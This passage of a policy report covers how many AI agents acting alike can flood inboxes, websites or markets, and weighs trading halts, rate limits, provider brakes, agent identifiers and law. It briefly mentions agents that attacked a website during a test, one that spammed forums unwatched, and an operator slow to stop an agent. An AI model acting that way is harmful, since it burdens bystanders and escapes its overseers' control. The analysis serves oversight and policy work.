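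Providers' records have gaps. A provider sees only its own customers, and if people run a downloaded model on their own computers, there may be no provider with records. Providers also have an interest in blaming an organiser, because the alternative may be that their model made thousands of customers' assistants behave alike, so it would be better for an outside investigator to check the records.

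Keeping logs as evidence also affects people who have nothing to do with the dispute. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves, as possible evidence in The New York Times's copyright case against the company.

### Markets and social platforms

Investigators of market crashes have much better records. After the 2010 flash crash, the SEC required US exchanges and brokers to build the *Consolidated Audit Trail*, a database that tracks orders for shares and options from the broker that receives them until they trade or expire. EU rules that took effect in 2018 require firms to report which person or algorithm made each trading decision. These records let a regulator check whether 50 sudden sell orders came from one fund or from 50.

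The records are less useful for finding out whether those 50 funds used the same AI model. The code a firm assigns to an algorithm can distinguish that algorithm from the firm's others without showing which provider supplied the model. Knowing who placed an order also doesn't explain why they placed it. The US government charged Sarao almost five years after the flash crash, although the exchange had records of his orders.

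Even in markets, privacy concerns limit what regulators collect. In February 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual American investors to the audit trail, because a data breach could expose this information. Regulators can still ask a broker for a customer's name.

A social platform may have only an email address or phone number for whoever runs an agent, and outsiders usually have less. Researchers learned how few human accounts were behind Moltbook's agents only because the site had left its database unsecured.

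In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), an influential decision, a New Jersey appeals court held that a claimant who wants a court to identify an anonymous poster must first try to notify the poster and produce evidence for the claim. The café owner might need the names to prove that someone organised the messages, but a court might not release them without that proof.

There are good reasons not to give platforms the same rules as exchanges. Mannocci and colleagues note that people hid their identities online during the Arab Spring to avoid government surveillance and reprisals. If every post were traceable to a person, organised campaigns would be easier to expose, but dissidents would also be easier to find.

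### Punishing the innocent and missing the organiser

A platform can wrongly punish people whom a campaign has only influenced. In July 2018, Facebook removed the page for a protest in Washington because the page that created it had fake administrators. The administrators had persuaded five genuine groups to co-host the event, and Facebook acknowledged that those groups had helped unwittingly. In both runs of one test in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulation, the detector flagged roughly 65 innocent channels, 11 of which had repeated the campaign's claims after reading them.

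How sure a platform should be depends on what it plans to do. If it considers a wrongful ban nine times as bad as missing a campaign account, it should ban an account only when the probability that the account belongs to a campaign is above 90%. In the invented example, a match barely met that standard when all the unconnected accounts belonged to people. If a match meant only a 2% probability, it would justify asking for more evidence but not banning anyone.

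Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and clear an organiser who claims that the agents merely share a model. They can sometimes test this claim, because an AI model, unlike a human crowd, can be rerun. Suppose 45 of 50 suspicious emails falsely claim that the café owner has a criminal record. Investigators could show the video to many fresh copies of the same assistant, with ordinary requests to complain, and count how often the claim appears. If it appears in half of the new emails, the chance that at least 45 of 50 independent emails would contain it is about two in a billion.

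That result would rule out the shared model as the whole explanation, but it wouldn't prove there was an organiser. The 50 assistants might all have read the same false article, so investigators would have to look for such an article and repeat the test with it included. They would also need to know which version of the model the viewers used, and the provider would need to have kept it.

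## Ways to prevent or limit the harm

Many ways of reducing a flood of messages work whether or not someone organised it, which may take investigators weeks to learn. An exchange can pause trading without knowing why everyone is selling, and an email service can protect a reader without knowing what the senders wanted. Venues like these can usually respond first, while deployers and providers can change what agents do before any message or order arrives.

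### Trading halts and price bands

US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. At 20%, they close for the day. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes separate rules for individual shares, which began with trial halts in June 2010, a month after the flash crash. Price bands later replaced those halts. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) explains that each band follows the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the best available prices stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

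A halt interrupts feedback, because programs that react to the last price get no new price to react to. It also gives people time to find out whether there is any news. However, anyone with a good reason to trade has to wait.

It is hard to measure whether trading halts work, because exchanges halt shares that are already in trouble and would probably have stayed volatile anyway. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, addressed this problem using the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which sets its limits on price moves in yen. If shares priced at ¥1,000 and ¥1,500 have the same ¥30 limit, the first pauses after a 3% move and the second after a 2% move, for reasons that have little to do with either company. Kasahara and Yamada used such differences among the 500 most valuable listings between 2014 and 2021, and found that pauses made prices less volatile afterwards and narrowed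 the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders could still place orders during a pause, and many of them pushed the price back towards its earlier level.

The benefits were weaker for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when many agents would be selling together. The study also focuses on pauses at the start of the trading day, so it provides less evidence about halts during a crash.

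Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, found that pauses on Nasdaq helped traders settle on a price but made the market more volatile afterwards. They compared pauses with similar price moves from before the pause rules existed, but Kasahara and Yamada object that the market may have changed in other ways between the two periods. In the European Union, Guillaumie and colleagues found lower volatility after halts but a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Halts probably calm individual shares, but the evidence is mixed on whether they make trading easier afterwards.

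Trading halts can also make people sell sooner, because they don't want to be stuck with shares they can't sell. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Subrahmanyam (1994) set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found signs of it in S&P 500 futures, whose price became more volatile as the market got closer to a halt.

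In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rules stopped trading on two of their first four days, and the government quickly abandoned them. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) presents a model in which a limit that is too tight can encourage the early selling it is meant to prevent, because it caps what early sellers lose if no crisis follows. AI agents could make the magnet effect stronger, because any of them can read an exchange's rules, and those that run on the same AI model may all decide to sell when prices are the same distance from the limit.

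Market-wide circuit breakers halted US stock trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that shares were more volatile just after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that the economist Hui Chen saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working before these halts. Chen recommends that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading as well as a large fall in prices.

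### The halts of 24 August 2015

The price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts on 24 August 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. More than 1,000 of the halts affected just 327 exchange-traded products, FA Magazine's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports. Most of these products are funds that hold many shares but trade like a single share.

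Prices had dropped sharply before the market opened, and the New York Stock Exchange's partly manual opening was slow. Five minutes after the official start, it had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, according to the SEC staff summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. With so many shares not yet trading, arbitrageurs couldn't easily tell what the funds that held them were worth, and some funds appeared to trade far below the value of their holdings.

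The market-wide halt never started. The S&P 500 index used the previous day's closing price for any share that hadn't opened on its main exchange. The official index therefore fell only 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%, enough to trigger a halt if the rule had used the fund's price.

Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, studied 462 funds for the SEC and found that 90 had at least one trading halt. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) describes one S&P 500 fund that had two. Between the two halts, the gap between its buying and selling prices rose to more than 250 times its normal size. For two other funds tracking the same index, the gap rose to about six times normal. The first halt may have scared buyers away, or a shortage of buyers may have caused both the halts and the wide gap.

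Halting one part of a connected system can disrupt the parts that depend on it. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a share's main exchange halts trading in it, trading nearly stops on other exchanges that stay open. Yet EU venues set their circuit breakers quite differently even for the same securities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on the calibration of circuit breakers* (2023).

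### Limits on messages and web requests

Email services mostly look for individual senders who send too many messages. Since February 2024, for example, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to prove who they are and to keep spam complaints low. The rule doesn't affect 4,000 people who each send two messages. Google also caps the number of messages a business account can receive, but the cap is 3,600 an hour, which is 30 times as many as the café owner can read.

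A limit could protect the recipient by counting all the messages that strangers send to one address. Instagram introduced something similar in 2021, when it let users temporarily hide comments and message requests from people who don't follow them or only recently started to, reasoning that much of the abuse in a pile-on comes from these people. But the café's next customer is probably a stranger too, so the owner would lose bookings by keeping such a setting on for long.

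Grouping similar messages could reduce the 67 hours of reading, which delaying them wouldn't do. If the email service sorted the 8,000 messages into groups of about 50, and each group took a minute to check, the owner would need less than three hours. But a group's summary might leave out a threat, or the one message that names the real culprit.

Websites can also set a *rate limit*, which turns away visitors who request too many pages in a given time. This works well against a single crawler that makes many requests but not against thousands of agents that each request a few pages, so a busy site also needs a limit on total traffic. The evidence for such limits is good, since engineers often needed them to end the persistent overloads that Huang, Magnusson and colleagues studied. But they also turn away people, and agents that retry immediately can keep the overload going.

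Sites can also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if crawlers obey the file, and Wikimedia's staff have seen some that don't. It is unclear whether the rules should apply when an agent opens a page at a user's request. Google says its tools generally ignore robots.txt in that situation.

Some sites instead require *proof of work*, in which a visitor's computer must solve a small puzzle before it gets a page. If each puzzle takes one second, someone who reads 20 pages waits an annoying 20 seconds in total. A company that copies ten million pages needs about 2,800 hours of computing, but at four cents an hour this costs around $110, which is trivial for an AI company. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in 2004 that an email puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would also stop many legitimate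 senders. Puzzles can still block crude crawlers that can't run them, but they may also block old phones and agents working for ordinary readers.

### What deployers can do

Financial firms have the strictest duties to control their own software. Under the US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, a broker must check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed a customer's credit limit or look like mistakes. EU rules require firms that use trading algorithms to set limits on price, order size and the number of messages, and to have an off switch that cancels all their waiting orders.

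These checks help when one firm makes a mistake. In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes, and the SEC later found that the firm had lacked adequate checks. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London accidentally entered an order to sell $444 billion of shares. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but an algorithm received the rest and sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and European share prices briefly fell.

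Such checks do much less to prevent harm from separate agents that act alike. Waddell & Reed's large sale in 2010 was intentional. If 1,000 funds each sell a modest amount, every order can pass its broker's checks even though the combined sale is large.

Reid and colleagues recommend similar limits for AI agents in general, such as a maximum number of actions per hour, but note that the right number is hard to choose. A limit of 20 emails an hour would stop an assistant stuck in a loop, but it wouldn't affect the café's viewers. Off switches also depend on someone using them, which MJ Rathbun's operator was slow to do.

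Random delays help when the harm comes from many agents acting at the same time. The booking site can handle 300 requests a second and normally gets 250, so it fails if 4,000 agents all contact it in the same second. If each agent first waits a random time of up to four minutes, together they add about 17 requests a second, which the site can handle. Waiting does little harm when nothing is urgent, but a trader who waits may get a worse price, so a firm that delays voluntarily can lose to one that doesn't. Delays help the café less, because the owner would still have 8,000 messages to read by the end of the week.

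An assistant could instead check how much its target has already received. If the café's email service published an hourly count, assistants could stop when it reached 120. But if all 4,000 check within the same minute, they all see a low number and send their messages. The service could solve this by letting assistants reserve one of 120 places each hour. Even then, a public count would let harassers see that their attack was working, and a dishonest business could fake a high count to avoid complaints. In Huang, Jiang and colleagues' server experiment, reports on total use didn't fully prevent overload either.

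### What providers can do

A provider can test a whole population of its agents before releasing a new version. If one run of the assistant costs ten cents, the provider can show the café video to 4,000 copies with different users' instructions and count the messages for $400. It is harder to know which situations to try and how other companies' agents will behave. Reid and colleagues suggest that companies bring their agents to a shared test site, which would be more realistic than using stand-ins for other companies' agents. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) proposes simulated economies in which regulators could test market rules before using them.

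Simulated results still depend on the designer's assumptions, and tests of any kind go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes tests against a handful of rivals, then faces dozens six months later.

Providers could also make their agents behave less alike. Suppose half of the viewers' assistants suggested waiting a day before complaining, and half of those users then lost interest. The owner would receive 6,000 messages instead of 8,000. The effect depends on what the provider varies. In Kohli's simulations, giving assistants different risk-rule settings reduced extreme selling, but adding random noise to their views slightly increased it. Variation also has drawbacks, because two customers who make the same request would get different service, and the provider would have more kinds of behaviour to test.

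A provider may also lose customers by restraining its assistants. Ben Bariach and Harry Law illustrate this in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026) with the crews of 100 fishing boats who hear a warning about whales. Ninety crews turn back, while the other ten keep fishing and return with full holds. Users angry that their assistants held back may switch to a rival whose assistants don't. Providers therefore have a stronger reason to adopt restraints if their competitors must do the same.

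During an event, a provider could warn or slow many agents at once, which would reduce the number of messages sent faster than any other measure could. A provider whose users included half of the café's viewers might notice 2,000 requests to contact one address within an hour. It could hold the messages, tell the users how many other people were writing, and ask whether they still wanted to send theirs. If half said no, the owner would have 1,000 fewer messages to read, saving nearly 17 hours at a minute each.

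But this would give a few companies the power to decide when millions of people's agents may speak or trade. A government could press these companies to slow complaints about a minister. A provider would also have to compare customers' private requests to notice the flood, though it could do this by counting addresses without reading the messages.

A central system for stopping agents is also a single point of failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals worldwide. A stop order sent by mistake or by a hacker could disable agents on a similar scale. Even a correct order could harm a market by stopping agents that would have been buying, as happened when trading firms' systems paused during the 2010 flash crash.

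These objections are strong against an off switch for all agents, but weaker against a brake that covers one target, expires after a few hours and lets users override it. Providers could also publish a record of each use of the brake, without naming the target, so that outsiders could check for abuse.

### Identifiers, incident reports and undoing actions

An agent identifier works a bit like a car's number plate. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, describes a hypothetical agent that recommends films and products on many services. It malfunctions and starts to spam forums and overload websites while its user isn't watching. Each service can block the agent, but it can then move to another. If it carried an identifier, services could recognise it as the same faulty agent.

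Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy of a model its own identifier. If 4,000 assistants were identified only by the same model's name, nobody could tell which one had sent a threat.

Identifiers help most when one principal runs many agents, or when one agent keeps misbehaving. Identifiers alone would do little for the café, since each of the 4,000 assistants could have a valid identifier belonging to a different person. But they would make it possible to limit messages per person rather than per account, so nobody could avoid the limit by opening 100 accounts.

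*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) discusses how to report incidents. Providers and venues could use shared reports to spot a pattern that each sees only in part. The paper asks how the people who run a reporting system would cope with a flood of false reports, and who should respond when an agent runs on someone's own computer. The experience of curl's maintainers shows that a flood of false reports is a realistic worry, and even accurate reports can overwhelm the people who read them.

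The paper also proposes *rollbacks*, which undo what an agent has done. Exchanges did this after the 2010 flash crash, when they cancelled the trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. That protected savers who had sold for almost nothing, but traders have less reason to buy in a crash if they fear that an exchange will cancel their purchases. An email service could similarly let senders withdraw unread messages, though recipients would still lose the time they had already spent reading others.

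### Anonymity and open access

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes that every agent in a market have an identifier tied to its owner's verified legal identity. This would make it much easier to find who is responsible for an agent. On the open web, the same rule would expose dissidents and victims of abuse.

It may be possible to trace an agent without making everyone identify themselves all the time. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that someone affected by an agent could send details of what it did to the company that supplies it, which would then find the run responsible. In the paper's example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in its own test, but the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify and contact OpenAI. The proposal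 protects anonymity only if suppliers refuse weak requests, and it is hard to apply to a downloaded model run at home.

To stop one person from posing as 500, a site's operators only need to know whether two agents have the same owner, not who that owner is. Reid and colleagues discuss *proof of personhood*, which would give each person at most one basic credential. Operators could in principle use it to count people without learning their names, but someone would have to issue the credentials and check for duplicates, often using official documents that not everyone has.

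If websites admit only agents with identifiers from large providers, they may shut out researchers, small search engines and people who run their own models. A fairer compromise would be to admit unidentified agents with a lower rate limit.

### Markets with built-in limits

Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in which agents would trade under rules that the software enforces. They mainly want to prevent a group of agents from developing dangerous abilities together, but several of their ideas also apply to ordinary overload.

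One option is a *micro-tax*, a tiny charge on each interaction between agents, which would make their owners pay for some of the harm they cause others. In the earlier example, where every hundredth message costs the café a $60 booking, the right charge would be 60 cents a message. It should apply only when the inbox is overloaded, because a message on a quiet day doesn't cost the café a booking. The charge would deter people who are only mildly annoyed, but it would also make complaining easier for the rich than for the poor, and a determined harasser could pay it. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such taxes have risks.

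They also propose deposits that agents would lose for behaving badly, and halts that start with higher fees or slower access for particular agents before stopping the whole market. A graduated response seems sensible because, in share markets, the expectation of a complete halt can make people rush to sell.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes separating the market where AI agents trade from the rest of the economy and controlling every connection between the two. *Permeability* is the paper's term for how much influence can pass between them. A completely sealed market would be safe but nearly useless, because an agent in it couldn't book a real hotel room. Each connection makes the market more useful but also lets harm spread to the rest of the economy. People could approve the important actions, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could produce more requests than people can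 check. These are designs for a future network, so there is no evidence yet that they work at scale. Companies may also avoid a safer market if a cheaper one lets their agents act faster.

### Why control weakens across organisations

Reid and colleagues, whose report the Australian government commissioned, sort agents into three tiers according to who sets the rules. The same measure becomes harder to apply in each tier:

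| Question | One organisation | Agreed shared rules | Open environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is an example? | A company's own support agents | A marketplace for many companies' agents | The open web |
| Who can stop the agents? | The company | The marketplace can pause trading, and members can stop their own agents | Deployers can stop their own agents, and venues can turn agents away |
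| Who can trace an action? | The company, from its own logs | The members, if they link their logs | Often nobody, because agents don't have to carry identifiers |
| Who can test the whole group? | The company | The members together | Nobody |

In one of the report's examples, a company mistakenly authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000 instead of $10,000. The company corrects the limit, but the agent checked it only once, at the start of the negotiation, and agrees to pay too much. If the seller were another department, the company could cancel the deal itself. In a marketplace, it would have to use the dispute process, unless the members had agreed on a cooling-off period that let it withdraw. On the open web, there may be no dispute process.

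To limit the harm when agents all switch to the same seller at once, Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace require a delay between each decision and the purchase. This gives sellers and regulators more time to respond. The delays should vary, because if every agent waited exactly one hour, the orders would still arrive together.

In the open tier, the report mostly advises companies to treat unknown agents as untrusted and to adopt shared standards voluntarily. Technical standards for identifiers already exist, but no widely trusted body exists to issue the identifiers. A provider can identify its own agents, but has little reason to identify agents that people run themselves.

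A company can enter a more open tier without noticing if it builds a help desk for human customers and some of them send agents it doesn't govern. The tiers can also overlap. The café's viewers act in an open environment, but one company runs the inbox. It can set rules for every message that arrives there, even though it can't control the assistants.

### What current law covers

The laws that deal most directly with group effects place duties on venues:

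| Law | What it requires | Does it cover group effects? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US trading halts and price bands | Exchanges pause trading after large price moves | Yes, whoever caused the move |
| EU financial markets directive (MiFID II), Article 48 | Venues must be able to halt or limit trading after a large price move | Yes, including moves in a related market |
| MiFID II, Article 17 | Firms must test and limit their own trading algorithms | Partly, since a firm's systems must not contribute to a disorderly market |
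| US market access rule | Brokers check the orders they send | No, each broker checks only its own |
| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from automated misuse | Yes, but not for email or small websites |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks | Partly, because it looks at each provider's model |

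The AI Act could require a provider to consider what happens when millions of people use its model. The voluntary code of practice for these duties lists collusion and miscoordination with other AI systems among the sources of risk. But no provider has to test its model together with its competitors' models. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses also call for assessing one system at a time, and most of those rules don't apply yet.

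No law in the table requires anyone to count how many messages different providers' assistants send to one person. Email services and AI providers could do so voluntarily, and the threat of liability might encourage them. A legal duty would be more reliable, but lawmakers would have to decide who may see the counts and what level should trigger action. They could begin by requiring large email services to offer an overload setting that the recipient controls. This would protect the café owner without identifying any sender or giving AI providers more power over what their users can say.
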